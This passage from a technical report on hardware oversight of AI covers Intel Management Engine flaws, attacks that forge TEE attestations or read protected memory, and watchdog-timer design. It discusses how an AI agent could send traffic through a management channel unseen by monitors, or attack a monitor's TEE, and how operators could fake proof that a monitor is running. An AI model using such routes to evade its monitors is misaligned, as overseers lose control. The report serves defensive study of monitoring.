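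Evdokimov also found no way to disable the engine. Owners could remove some of its firmware but not all, because the engine helps start the computer. Many computers of that period shut down after about half an hour if the engine's essential firmware was missing. Owners could not write a replacement either, because the engine runs only code that Intel has signed.

### What researchers disclosed in 2017

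In May 2017 Intel disclosed CVE-2017-5689, a flaw that let an attacker bypass AMT's login over the network. *Intel AMT vulnerability. Life after CVE-2017-5689* (Evdokimov, 2017) traces the flaw to AMT's web interface. An attacker who could reach that interface on a machine where AMT was set up could use all of AMT's remote controls. The flaw was in AMT versions dating back to 2010. Intel wrote the fix, but as with the MegaRAC flaw, owners had to wait for each computer maker to release it.

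Intel's servers did not run AMT, so this flaw mostly affected business PCs. A second set of flaws, which Intel disclosed that November in advisory SA-00086, also affected servers. Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the security company Positive Technologies had found memory errors that let them run their own unsigned code inside the Management Engine. Intel then reviewed its firmware and found related errors in the server version. The affected products included Xeon Scalable processors, which are common in data centres.

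Most of these attacks required local access to the computer, though one worked remotely for someone who already had AMT administrator rights. A successful attacker could run code beneath the operating system, where the owner's security software could not check for it. Intel released corrected firmware, but Ermolov and Goryachy warned that an attacker who could write to the chip holding the firmware could reinstall the old version. Amnpardaz later described the same weakness in HPE's servers.

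Determined researchers got past Intel's restrictions, but the restrictions made the work slow and specialised, so few people were looking for flaws during the years when they were present.

### How PLATINUM used a legitimate feature

An attacker can also benefit from an isolated controller that has no flaw. In June 2017 Microsoft reported that a hacking group it calls PLATINUM had used AMT's Serial-over-LAN feature. This feature sends text between a computer and a remote administrator through the Management Engine, so the administrator can work on a machine whose operating system has failed.

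PLATINUM had been active since at least 2009 and had attacked governments, intelligence agencies and defence institutes in South and Southeast Asia, according to SecurityWeek. Earlier versions of its file-transfer tool used the operating system's normal networking functions, but the new version used the AMT channel. This traffic bypassed the operating system's networking software, so a firewall or network monitor running on the computer could not detect it.

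SecurityBrief Asia reported that Microsoft, working with Intel, found that the tool did not exploit any vulnerability in AMT. The attackers had already broken into the networks, and the channel worked only on computers where AMT was set up. Microsoft had seen the tool on only a few machines and knew of no earlier malware that had misused this feature.

A patch could not fix this problem because the feature was working as Intel intended. The practical defences were to turn AMT off where nobody needed it and to monitor traffic elsewhere on the network, such as at a separate firewall, where it was still visible. The same precautions would apply to an AI agent with administrator rights on its host. If the agent can use a management channel on the host, a monitor that watches only the operating system's network connections may miss what the agent sends through that channel.

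### Whether owners should accept a supervisor they cannot audit

Intel argues that the Management Engine lets a company with thousands of PCs repair and update them remotely, even when the operating system is broken or infected. To do this, the engine must be independent of the operating system. It also accepts only code signed by Intel, which makes it harder for an attacker to install an implant. Intel has said that it does not put backdoors in its products, and that they do not give it access to a computer without the owner's permission.

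In May 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the Management Engine a security hazard. It objected that owners had to depend on a powerful computer they could neither examine nor turn off, and it asked Intel to give owners a way to limit the engine. The objection holds even if Intel hid no backdoor, and no one has produced public evidence that Intel hid one. An accidental flaw in the engine gives an attacker the same access as a backdoor, and the owner has no independent way to tell whether someone has used it.

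In August 2017 researchers at Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that stops the Intel Management Engine early in startup. The setting was named after the High Assurance Platform, a US government programme for secure computers. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting for computer makers whose customers were evaluating the programme, but said it had tested the setting only to a limited extent and did not officially support it. A few manufacturers, including Purism and System76, later sold laptops with the engine disabled.

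The setting stops most of the engine's work only after the hardware has started, so owners still have to trust the code that runs first. In March 2020 Positive Technologies reported a serious flaw in this startup code, which Intel cannot rewrite in chips it has already sold. Intel had issued updates to block known ways of exploiting the flaw, and it advised owners to keep physical control of their machines.

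The setting's existence weakens the claim that the engine has to keep running for a computer to work. It also suggests that some government customers, or their suppliers, considered the engine an unnecessary risk. Ordinary buyers had no documented way to turn it off.

In September 2020 Intel disclosed and fixed another critical AMT flaw, CVE-2020-8758, which an attacker could exploit over the network without logging in. Both sides can cite this as evidence, because it shows that Intel was still finding and repairing serious flaws. In 2022 Eclypsium analysed leaked messages from the ransomware group Conti and found that its members had been researching ways to attack the Management Engine.

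Open firmware would have let owners commission their own checks, though OpenBMC's record shows that it would not have guaranteed fewer flaws. An owner with questions about the Management Engine has to accept Intel's answers or pay specialists to reverse-engineer the firmware.

In AI oversight, a regulator has good reason to support the critics' demand for a monitor that outsiders can audit, because otherwise it must trust the manufacturer about the most powerful component in the server. It has much less reason to support their demand for an off switch, at least one that the monitored company can use without anyone noticing. The company may reasonably refuse to install a device that can read all of its servers' memory if it can neither inspect the device nor turn it off. Proposals for auditable supervisor chips, such as Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor, are meant to make monitoring acceptable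 to both parties.

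## Trusted execution environments: forged attestations and broken isolation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) should be harder to impersonate than an iLO controller, because the processor signs its attestation reports with a key that other software cannot access. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers stole such keys, obtained valid signatures on false statements, and read the memory of protected virtual machines.

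### What the processors and GPUs promise

Intel sells two TEE technologies for servers. SGX, the older one, protects part of a program. Developers divide an application into a trusted part, which runs in encrypted memory, and an untrusted part, which communicates with the operating system. The trusted part can be small enough to review thoroughly. But ANSSI notes that some developers use frameworks that put the whole application in the trusted part, which removes this advantage.

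Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so customers can move existing software into one without rewriting it. In an ordinary cloud, whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that creates and runs the virtual machines on a server, can read every customer's memory. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory under a separate key and is supposed to stop the hypervisor from altering it.

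AI models mostly run on GPUs, which these technologies do not cover by themselves. NVIDIA offers a confidential computing mode on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, this mode protects model weights, training data and prompts while they are in use, even on hardware that several customers share.

The protection varies by GPU generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100, a Hopper chip, encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU, but not data in the GPU's own memory or on the direct links between GPUs. The B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts both the memory and the links.

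A GPU cannot provide this protection alone. According to an NVIDIA developer article, the processor blocks the GPU from reading a confidential virtual machine's memory, so NVIDIA's driver runs inside the virtual machine and exchanges encrypted data with the GPU through a shared area. The software in the virtual machine therefore controls what the GPU computes. The GPU's attestation report can show that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, but a customer needs the processor's report to know which software is sending the GPU work.

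According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote party checks both Intel's report on the virtual machine and NVIDIA's report on the GPU when a server uses Intel TDX. The GPU releases its session keys only if the whole chain is valid. The customer can then send in secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model. NVIDIA says the check typically happens once, at startup.

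A genuine GPU report does not make up for a false processor report, because the software controlling the GPU may still be running without protection. Even if both reports are genuine, they may describe a different machine from the one that receives the customer's data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers this problem.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of confidential GPUs, calls NVIDIA's part of the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Its researchers had to reconstruct how the system worked before they could test it, as NVIDIA's own security team had to do with closed BMC firmware.

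### Attacks that need physical access

A server's memory modules sit outside the processor, so someone who opens the machine can put a device called an interposer between the two. TEEs encrypt the data that passes through it, and for years their defenders could also argue that the equipment was too expensive for most attackers. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that earlier research put the cost at around $170,000.

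That argument failed in the autumn of 2025. Two independent teams published WireTap and Battering RAM, interposer attacks on SGX. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) describes both as specific to its third-generation Xeon processors, which use older DDR4 memory. Weeks later, on 28 October, Chuang and colleagues disclosed TEE.fail, which extended WireTap to the DDR5 memory in newer servers. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000 and judged it to be within a hobbyist's abilities.

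Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that Intel's system classed as trusted. SGX and TDX attestation both depend on one Intel-signed component, so a key from that component undermines both. Anyone who holds the key can sign any statement about any computer, even one without a working TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the attack takes about 15 minutes. It adds that the team forged a report with nonsensical measurements, which still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

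The team then used its forged Intel reports to defeat NVIDIA's checks without breaking the GPU. It presented a GPU attestation from a different computer, and the forged processor report made that attestation appear to come from the team's own machine. A programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

The same method could deceive an overseer. Suppose a regulator requires a company to run an approved monitor in a confidential virtual machine beside its AI model. With a stolen key, the company could run the model without the monitor and still send valid-looking proof that the monitor was running.

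Replacing the attestation system would not have solved the whole problem. On Secret, a blockchain network that promises private transactions, every participating machine's TEE held the same master key. Without using the stolen Intel key, the researchers took another key from one machine's TEE, which let them obtain the master key and so remove confidentiality from the entire network. An oversight scheme that gave all its monitors one shared key would have the same weakness.

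AMD's processors were also vulnerable to TEE.fail. The researchers tested SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding, a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a virtual machine's memory. The feature did not stop the attack because the interposer reads the memory connection directly. The researchers extracted signing keys belonging to a program inside the virtual machine.

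An attack from September 2026 was cheaper still. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts for one device, excluding assembly and the cost of the research. The team published its designs, so other people would not need to repeat the research. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and can do the rest in software, provided they also control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. A server's operator normally controls both.

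DDRop is also harder to notice because its interposer is compact and runs at full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory.

On Intel TDX, the researchers got their own virtual machine, which could contain any backdoor, to pass attestation as an approved one. They also switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which let the hypervisor read its memory. The victim's attestation status did not change, so a customer who asked for a new report would have seen nothing wrong. TDX has an optional, stronger integrity mode that prevents the switch to debug mode but not the forged attestation. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop also affects server versions of SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, but the researchers demonstrated forged attestation only on TDX.

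The two attacks call for different responses. After TEE.fail, Intel could in principle revoke a stolen key once somebody discovered the theft. DDRop leaves no stolen key to revoke, because the key never leaves the processor and Intel's own software signs the false statement on a genuine chip.

### The design choices behind these attacks

TEE.fail and DDRop exploit different weaknesses in how server processors encrypt memory. One is that the encryption repeats itself. For a secret key *k*, a memory address *a* and a piece of data *p*, the processor stores

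*c* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *p*),

where *E* is the encryption function and *c* is the encrypted result. The function is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, *c* is identical both times. An observer cannot decrypt *c* directly but can see that a value has recurred, and such patterns can reveal secrets.

The other weakness is the lack of a freshness check. The processor decrypts whatever it finds at an address, and an old value of *c* decrypts just as well as the current one, so the processor cannot tell that the data is out of date. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare the memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If someone prevents a new line from being written, the owner will later read the old line as if it were current.

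Stale memory could be a particular problem for a monitor because much of its work depends on keeping records. The monitor might apply old rules or use an earlier count of a customer's computing use. Nobody has demonstrated this against an AI monitor, but the processor would have no way to alert the monitor if it happened.

In principle, a version number *n* that changes with every write would address both weaknesses. The processor would store *E*(*k*, *a*, *n*, *p*), so repeated data would no longer look the same. If it also kept a trustworthy record of the latest *n* for each address, it could reject old copies. Keeping that record for every block of memory takes up space and slows the machine down.

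Intel's earlier version of SGX, for PCs, had stronger protection but could encrypt only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that manufacturers gave up integrity guarantees and protection against replayed data when they moved to servers, where Intel wanted to support up to a terabyte. Large AI models need that much space, but a monitor as small as *BARE-AI*'s does not, so a designer could accept the drawbacks of stronger encryption for the monitor without applying it to the model. The designer would need suitable hardware, because manufacturers now offer these TEEs only on servers.

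Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the encryption by updating the processor's microcode, its low-level instructions. Existing chips will therefore have this weakness for as long as they are in use. A general freshness check would probably also require new chips, because the processor would need somewhere to store version numbers and a way to check them on every read.

### Software-only attacks on AMD SEV-SNP

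AMD states that SEV-SNP is meant to withstand attackers who control the hypervisor. Several recent attacks on SEV-SNP needed no device attached to the memory, so they fell within AMD's threat model.

Most of these attacks target the same component. AMD's processors contain a security co-processor that sets up a table recording who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. This table stops the hypervisor from tampering with a confidential virtual machine. If an attacker can interfere while the co-processor sets up the table, or change how its later reads and writes reach memory, the protection can fail even though the encryption still works.

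*RMPocalypse* (October 2025) demonstrated an attack on this table and reported that it affected every AMD processor generation with SEV-SNP, from Zen 3 to Zen 5. A group at ETH Zurich then found related flaws in how the chip routes the co-processor's memory traffic, which it named Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior.

The Fabricked attack became public in April 2026. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes it to a missing check in the co-processor's firmware, which an attacker with administrator rights on the server could exploit. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5 and used it to read confidential memory and forge attestation reports. BreakFAST, which Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde describe in *BREAKFAST*, requires control of the hypervisor and tricks the co-processor into writing values of the attacker's choosing to memory. AMD's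 *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes another flaw, apparently Staleus, that could cause recent changes to a virtual machine's memory to be lost, though the attacker also had to get the timing exactly right.

The Mior attack followed in November 2026. It leaves critical memory protections uninitialised when the server starts, although the startup appears to succeed. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attacker needs control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card. *Mior* (2026) describes the attack as software-only because the card can be an ordinary one.

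The Mior team could then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, the team gave a malicious virtual machine the attestation measurement of a harmless one. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. The team tested one Zen 5 chip and thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected. The flaw is separate from Fabricked, so AMD's fix for Fabricked did not stop it.

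*SKYFALL*, which became public the same week, describes a different attack, in which highly privileged software could recover sensitive data from the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google found that the data could remain there after the processor should have cleared it. The attack builds on a group of AMD flaws disclosed in July 2025 and exploits gaps in the earlier fixes. AMD assigned the new flaw CVE-2026-40671.

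The SKYFALL team recovered part of a confidential virtual machine's saved state and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, the team altered the test machine so that it paused at the right moment, but says a real attacker could achieve the timing another way. The same flaw exposed decrypted microcode updates and memory reserved for the server's firmware. These results concern secrecy, whereas Mior also let the attacker change the protected program and misreport which program was running, which makes it the more serious attack for someone relying on a monitor.

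*StackWarp* (2026) presents another software-based attack, which changes a protected virtual machine's stack pointer, a value the machine uses to keep track of its work. The researchers say this fully breaks SEV-SNP's integrity. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* shows that AMD began releasing fixes in mid-2025, about half a year before the researchers published.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | AMD server chips | Fix |
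|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Control of the host | Several EPYC generations | Microcode or firmware from mid-2025 |
| Fabricked | Administrator rights on the server | Confirmed on Zen 5; fixes also cover Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Firmware from November and December 2025 |
| CVE-2025-54509 (apparently Staleus) | Control of the hypervisor and precise timing | Fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC | Firmware from November and December 2025 |
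| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a plug-in device | Tested on Zen 5; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Co-processor firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| SKYFALL | Control of the hypervisor | EPYC processors | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

AMD gave Fabricked a severity score of 5.9 out of 10 and CVE-2025-54509 a score of 4.0. Scoring systems give lower ratings to attacks that require extensive privileges, which is reasonable for most software because someone with full control of the server has little left to gain. But confidential computing is meant to protect against an attacker who has that control.

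The cluster of AMD attacks does not show that Intel's TDX is safer against software attacks, because one research group found several of them by returning to the same part of AMD's design. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. Some of the two companies' fixes were still pending or unavailable.

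### Patches and new silicon

AMD can fix the software-only flaws with firmware or microcode updates, but the updates do not reach every server at once. AMD gives platform firmware to server makers, which must then release BIOS updates for their own products. Its fixes for Mior and SKYFALL were dated 12 August 2026, but server makers were not due to receive the corresponding platform firmware until November or December. Fixes for embedded versions of the chips were due later. Owners of servers with the MegaRAC flaw had to wait for fixes to pass through a similar supply chain.

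One advantage of TEEs over BMCs here is that a remote customer can check whether an update is in place. An attestation report includes the firmware version, which ANSSI recommends checking, and AMD's bulletin on Fabricked gives the minimum version customers should require. The processor signs the report with an internal key, so the report is much better evidence than a version number on an iLO login page.

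This check works only if the owner cannot forge the report. TEE.fail extracted keys from machines that already had every update, so requiring the newest version would not have excluded those machines. According to the forum post on TEE.fail, Intel assigned it no CVE number, the identifier companies use to track known vulnerabilities, so a company that looked only for unpatched CVEs would miss it.

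Some physical attacks exploit flaws that can be fixed. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the security co-processor. AMD considered this outside its threat model but released fixes as an extra layer of defence, which it could do because the flaw was in firmware. TEE.fail, by contrast, exploits the memory encryption itself, which firmware cannot change.

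To defend against TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues suggest controlling where the hardware is. A customer could accept attestations only from machines in a known, secure data centre, or only from processors on an approved list. Several blockchain networks have begun adopting such checks. These measures do not change the encryption and rely on the people guarding the building.

### The manufacturers' reply

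Intel says in its announcement on TEE.fail that physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope. NVIDIA also treats advanced physical attacks on its confidential GPUs as out of scope, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026).

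There is a reasonable case for this position. Every security product has limits, and AMD set this one before the attack, in the list of excluded threats it refers to in its technical paper on SEV-SNP. Cloud data centres also restrict physical access with guards, locks and access records. A customer who trusts the cloud company but fears that hackers might take over its software can benefit from a TEE even if the TEE cannot resist an attacker who connects a device to the memory.

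De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which owns the servers. They list several ways an attacker could get the brief access DDRop needs. A rogue technician or contractor might open the server, someone might tamper with it during delivery, or a government might compel the provider to grant access.

Customers also use TEEs in places the manufacturers did not have in mind. Many blockchain networks let anyone join from anywhere with a machine that passes attestation, so the person the TEE is meant to restrain often keeps the machine at home or in their office. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users of TEEs must make sure they trust their cloud provider. This advice is sensible, but it gives up much of the appeal of TEEs for customers who did not want to trust a cloud provider.

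The manufacturers also exclude some non-physical attacks. Using a toolkit called SNPeek, researchers showed that a malicious hypervisor could learn about a confidential virtual machine from side channels (indirect signs such as timing). AMD's response, *SNPeek*, says that these techniques are already known, documented and out of scope. It advises developers to write programs whose timing and memory use do not depend on secrets, and says that new features on Zen 5 address some of the leaks. A monitor's developer would have to follow this advice, or a hostile operator might learn what the monitor was checking without breaking into it.

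ANSSI accepts the manufacturers' description of what their products cover, and concludes from it that confidential computing is less safe than running software on one's own premises, contrary to what commercial providers often claim. It tells customers who fear a targeted attack by their provider to switch to one they trust or use their own hardware in a controlled place. It adds that attackers and researchers have regularly bypassed these protections since they appeared about ten years ago.

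ANSSI also found that no TEE for secure remote computing had been evaluated under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. At the time, the scheme had no standard set of requirements for one. Customers therefore rely on the manufacturers' documentation and whatever independent researchers find. ANSSI published its paper on 1 October 2025, before TEE.fail, DDRop and most of the software attacks described here, all of which support its caution.

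### How the reply holds up against each adversary

The manufacturers' reply is most convincing when the adversary is an AI workload. A model running on a server cannot open the case and attach a device to the memory, so it cannot carry out TEE.fail without a person's help. DDRop also needs a person to visit the machine, though only once. If the model runs in its own virtual machine, it doesn't control the hypervisor either, so it would have to break out of the virtual machine before it could use the software attacks.

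An AI agent with full administrator rights on the host is more dangerous. If it also controlled the hypervisor, it would have the access needed for SKYFALL, and a monitor in a confidential virtual machine would depend on AMD's patches. Physical security would not help. A company using a TEE to monitor such an agent should pay more attention to software flaws than to interposer attacks, even though those cannot be patched.

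A remote intruder on the management network also has no physical access, so the reply holds here as well. But this intruder may be able to change more than the hypervisor, because administrators can use a BMC to replace a server's startup firmware (BIOS), and Mior depends on control of that firmware. The Mior paper points out that AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is supposed to remain secure even if an attacker has modified it. The defence here is to install AMD's fixes and keep intruders out of the BMCs.

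When the attacker owns the machine, the reply amounts to an admission that the TEE is not enough. The owner can open the server at any time and work on it for as long as necessary, and already controls the hypervisor and BIOS. For anyone who can afford a server full of AI chips, $159 or even $1,000 is trivial. Checking the server's location does not help if the suspect owns the building, because the check would correctly confirm that the machine was where it should be.

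An insider with physical access is a less severe case, because the company can guard against them by recording visits, inspecting machines afterwards and requiring two people to be present whenever someone opens a server. A regulator overseeing the company cannot rely on these measures unless its own staff take part in them or it can fit seals that reveal tampering.

These results also weaken Petrie and Aarne's case for relying on TEEs in domestic regulation, which assumed that defeating TEEs would take a major effort. TEE.fail and DDRop show that a few employees might be able to defeat them, and far fewer people would then have to keep the secret than in a project involving a whole engineering department.

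With TEE.fail, a company might need to open only one server, because a key taken from one processor can sign attestation reports about others. A regulator could make this harder by recording every processor's unique identifier and rejecting reports that give the same identifier for two servers. The company would then have to extract a key from each processor it wanted to misrepresent, or install a device like DDRop in each server, which would leave more physical evidence for an inspector to find.

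## Watchdog timers: from spacecraft and cars to remotely signed permission

A watchdog timer is far simpler than a confidential virtual machine, so it has much less for an attacker to exploit. Engineers have used watchdogs for decades in spacecraft, cars and factory equipment, mostly to recover from accidental faults. Two space missions and a court case about a car's throttle show what a watchdog can detect and what it can miss.

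### How a watchdog works

A watchdog timer resets the processor when the software hangs and fails to restart the countdown. The reset must leave the system in a safe state, according to Analog Devices' *Using the Secure Microcontroller Watchdog Timer*.

Crashed software can easily satisfy a simple counter by accident, because it often keeps running in some form and may still send renewals. Engineers refine the counter in three standard ways.

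- **A separate clock.** If the watchdog shares the processor's clock and that clock fails, the countdown stops too and no reset occurs. Ganssle (2011), in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, recommends a separate chip with its own clock, which can cost about 50 cents.
- **A time window.** The watchdog resets the system if a renewal comes too early as well as too late. A crashed program stuck in a short loop might send thousands of renewals a second, which a simple watchdog would accept. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508-2 includes watchdogs with and without a window, according to Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Part 4*.
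- **A question.** The watchdog sends the software a changing question and resets the system if the answer is wrong or late. Designers can make the answer depend on several parts of the program, so that software that skips one of them gets it wrong.

Ganssle describes a related trick for simple watchdogs. The program adds a fixed number to a variable at each of two checkpoints and sends a renewal only if the total is right. A crashed program that jumps straight to the renewal code will usually have the wrong total.

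### Clementine

The US launched the Clementine spacecraft in January 1994 to test lightweight components. It mapped the Moon for two months, then left lunar orbit for the asteroid Geographos. On 7 May, according to NASA's *Clementine*, a computer problem caused a thruster to fire until the propellant ran out. This left the spacecraft spinning at about 80 revolutions per minute, and controllers had to cancel the asteroid flyby.

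In Ganssle's fuller account, the processor hit an arithmetic error of a kind it had already handled about 3,000 times. The data reaching Earth then turned to nonsense and froze. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. A hardware reset worked, but by then almost no fuel remained.

Clementine's designers worried about a runaway thruster and wrote a timeout to shut it off. The timeout was part of the software, so it failed when the software hung. The processor had a built-in hardware watchdog, but the project left it unused over the objections of its lead software designer.

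Ganssle blames this decision for the loss of the mission, but he also reports that the software team thought a simple watchdog might not have caught the failure. If the crashed program had happened to keep sending renewals, the watchdog would not have fired.

A NASA engineering lesson, *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997), describes a mission that ended in a similar way. The thrusters kept firing after they should have stopped. The project had planned an independent watchdog but never built it because resources were short. The lesson's abstract traces the failure to a faulty countdown timer whose fix the team had left out of a software upload. The abstract does not name the spacecraft. If the spacecraft was Clementine, the two accounts disagree about the original fault, but both say the watchdog was missing.

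Controllers had already revived Clementine's computer with hardware resets about 16 times before the crash that emptied its fuel tanks. The National Academies' *Mission Implementation* reports that the spacecraft launched before the team had written and tested all of its software, and that the operations team was exhausted by the end of the lunar mapping. In effect, the controllers did the job of a watchdog timer, and they were quick enough for the earlier crashes but not for the last one. A company that relies on its staff to notice when an AI monitor goes silent is taking a similar risk.

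### Mars Pathfinder

Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997. A few days into the mission, the spacecraft began resetting itself, losing data each time, according to *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* (Jones, 1997), a widely shared summary of a conference talk. Reeves (1997), who led the spacecraft's software team, responded with a first-hand account, *What really happened on Mars?*

The fault was a priority inversion, as Dr. Dobb's explains. Pathfinder's computer ran many tasks and let urgent ones interrupt the rest. A low-priority task that collected weather data sometimes held a shared resource that an urgent task needed, so the urgent task had to wait. The wait was normally short, but a medium-priority task that started in the meantime could keep the weather task from finishing and delay the urgent one much longer.

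A watchdog on Mars Pathfinder reset the computer at least four times because an urgent task had waited too long, according to *The case of Mysterious System Resets on Mars Pathfinder*. Ganssle credits the watchdog with saving the mission, because it kept bringing the spacecraft back until engineers found the bug and sent new code to Mars. Their fix temporarily raised the priority of any task holding up a more urgent one.

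The safeguard worked because it responded to a delay in an important task. The rest of the computer was still busy, so a watchdog that checked only for activity would probably have missed the problem.

The resets alerted the engineers to the fault but did not remove it. Ganssle advises designers to make every reset visible and to save information about its cause. He describes a product whose watchdog was resetting it up to several thousand times a second without notifying users, so customers thought it was just slow. An AI monitor that restarts automatically should likewise report each restart, so that faults don't go unnoticed.

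### Toyota's throttle software

In October 2013 a jury in Oklahoma heard *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about a 2005 Camry that had accelerated out of control and crashed. The plaintiffs included Jean Bookout and the estate of Barbara Schwarz (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). The software engineer Michael Barr was one of their expert witnesses. Barr recounts in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) that lawyers for many people suing Toyota had hired him to examine the company's code. His team had access to it for about 18 months.

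The Camry's engine computer ran 24 tasks, all meant to run continuously. One of them, known in court as Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle. In his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr argued that corrupted memory could stop one task while the others kept running. If Task X stopped, another task would keep driving the throttle motor with the last command it received, and the accelerator pedal would have no effect. In one vehicle test, this led to 30 seconds of unintended acceleration when Task X stopped.

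The engine computer had a hardware watchdog, but the routine that renewed it ran at every tick of a hardware timer, even if tasks had stopped. Barr concluded that, for most tasks, the watchdog could never detect that the task had stopped.

Barr's slides list what happened when each of the 24 tasks died. The watchdog reset the computer in only one case. Fifteen deaths went undetected in at least one vehicle test. In the other eight cases, a different safeguard acted, sometimes only after the driver had pressed or released a pedal.

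The Camry had other layers of protection, but Barr found gaps in them too. All five of the computer's fail-safe modes ran inside Task X, so they stopped when it did. A second chip monitored the main processor, but it could not detect what the driver intended once Task X had died. If the driver was already braking when Task X died, one of the chip's checks worked only after the driver fully released the brake.

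A Toyota witness said in a deposition that the company did not receive the source code for the monitoring chip or review its software design. Barr therefore proposed that the chip use a more direct check and reset the engine computer whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He said the existing hardware could do this at no extra cost per car.

NASA had examined Toyota's electronics for the US road safety regulator, and reported in February 2011 that it had found no electronic fault capable of causing dangerous high-speed acceleration. Barr stressed that NASA had not ruled out a software cause and had worked from wrong information. NASA believed that the main processor's memory had error correction, but the memory had none. NASA had also heard that the software used 41% of a critical area of memory, while Barr calculated 94%. NASA's report did discuss a hypothetical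 fault that would open the throttle while the watchdog kept receiving renewals.

Barr testified for the plaintiffs. Toyota's expert argued that the throttle system had several layers of protection, and a Toyota witness said in a deposition that all software has bugs and the question is whether a bug matters. Barr could not say for certain which defect had caused the crash, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence. The jury found Toyota liable, and the company settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

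The verdict does not prove that a dead task caused the crash. Barr's criticism of the watchdog is better supported, because it rests on the code and vehicle tests rather than a reconstruction of the accident. Barr showed that the watchdog would have missed many faults if they had occurred, which is compatible with NASA's having looked for a fault that would explain the reported incidents and not found one.

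### What a renewal proves

Each renewal in the Camry proved that the timer routine was running but was no evidence that Task X was running. On Pathfinder, by contrast, the reset depended on whether an important task was running on time.

Ganssle's solution is to make every task contribute to the renewal. Each task *i* adds one to its own count, *c*ᵢ, whenever it runs. A dedicated watchdog task, the only one allowed to send renewals, checks at regular intervals that

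*m*ᵢ ≤ *c*ᵢ ≤ *M*ᵢ

for every task, where *m*ᵢ and *M*ᵢ are the lowest and highest reasonable counts. If all the counts are in range, it sends a renewal and sets them back to zero. A task that runs every 50 milliseconds should reach about 20 in a second. A dead task stays at zero, so the renewal does not go out and the watchdog resets the system. Engineers can find sensible limits by recording the counts while they test the product.

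These counts show that each task ran, but not that it ran correctly. Ganssle acknowledges that no watchdog detects software working with corrupted data unless the corruption also disrupts the software's timing.

An AI monitor could fail in the same ways. Suppose one process collects an AI agent's actions, another judges whether they are dangerous, and a third sends a regular "still running" message to headquarters. The messages could continue long after the judging process stopped. Counting would catch that failure, but it would miss a judging process that was running normally on empty input. To catch that, someone would have to occasionally send the monitor a known dangerous example and check that it raised an alarm.

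All these designs assume failures are accidental. Even a watchdog that requires the correct answer to a question offers little protection against an intruder who controls the software, because the code that computes the answer is on the same machine.

### The authenticated watchdog

*Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber et al., 2019) addresses this weakness by moving the authority to renew the timer off the machine. Its authenticated watchdog extends the countdown only when it receives a message signed by a remote server. If none arrives in time, the watchdog resets the device into recovery code that the intruder cannot change.

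Xu and colleagues designed the CIDER system for owners of large numbers of cheap internet-connected devices, such as traffic lights and lift controllers. If an intruder took over all of them at once, sending a technician to each would be slow and expensive. They say a server has "dominance" over a device if it can choose any code and force the device to run it within a bounded time. Attestation only identifies the software a device is running, whereas dominance lets the server replace it.

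CIDER works as follows.

1. After a reset, CIDER's startup code runs before any other software that an intruder could have changed. It uses a secret built into the device to create signing keys, then locks the secret away until the next reset.
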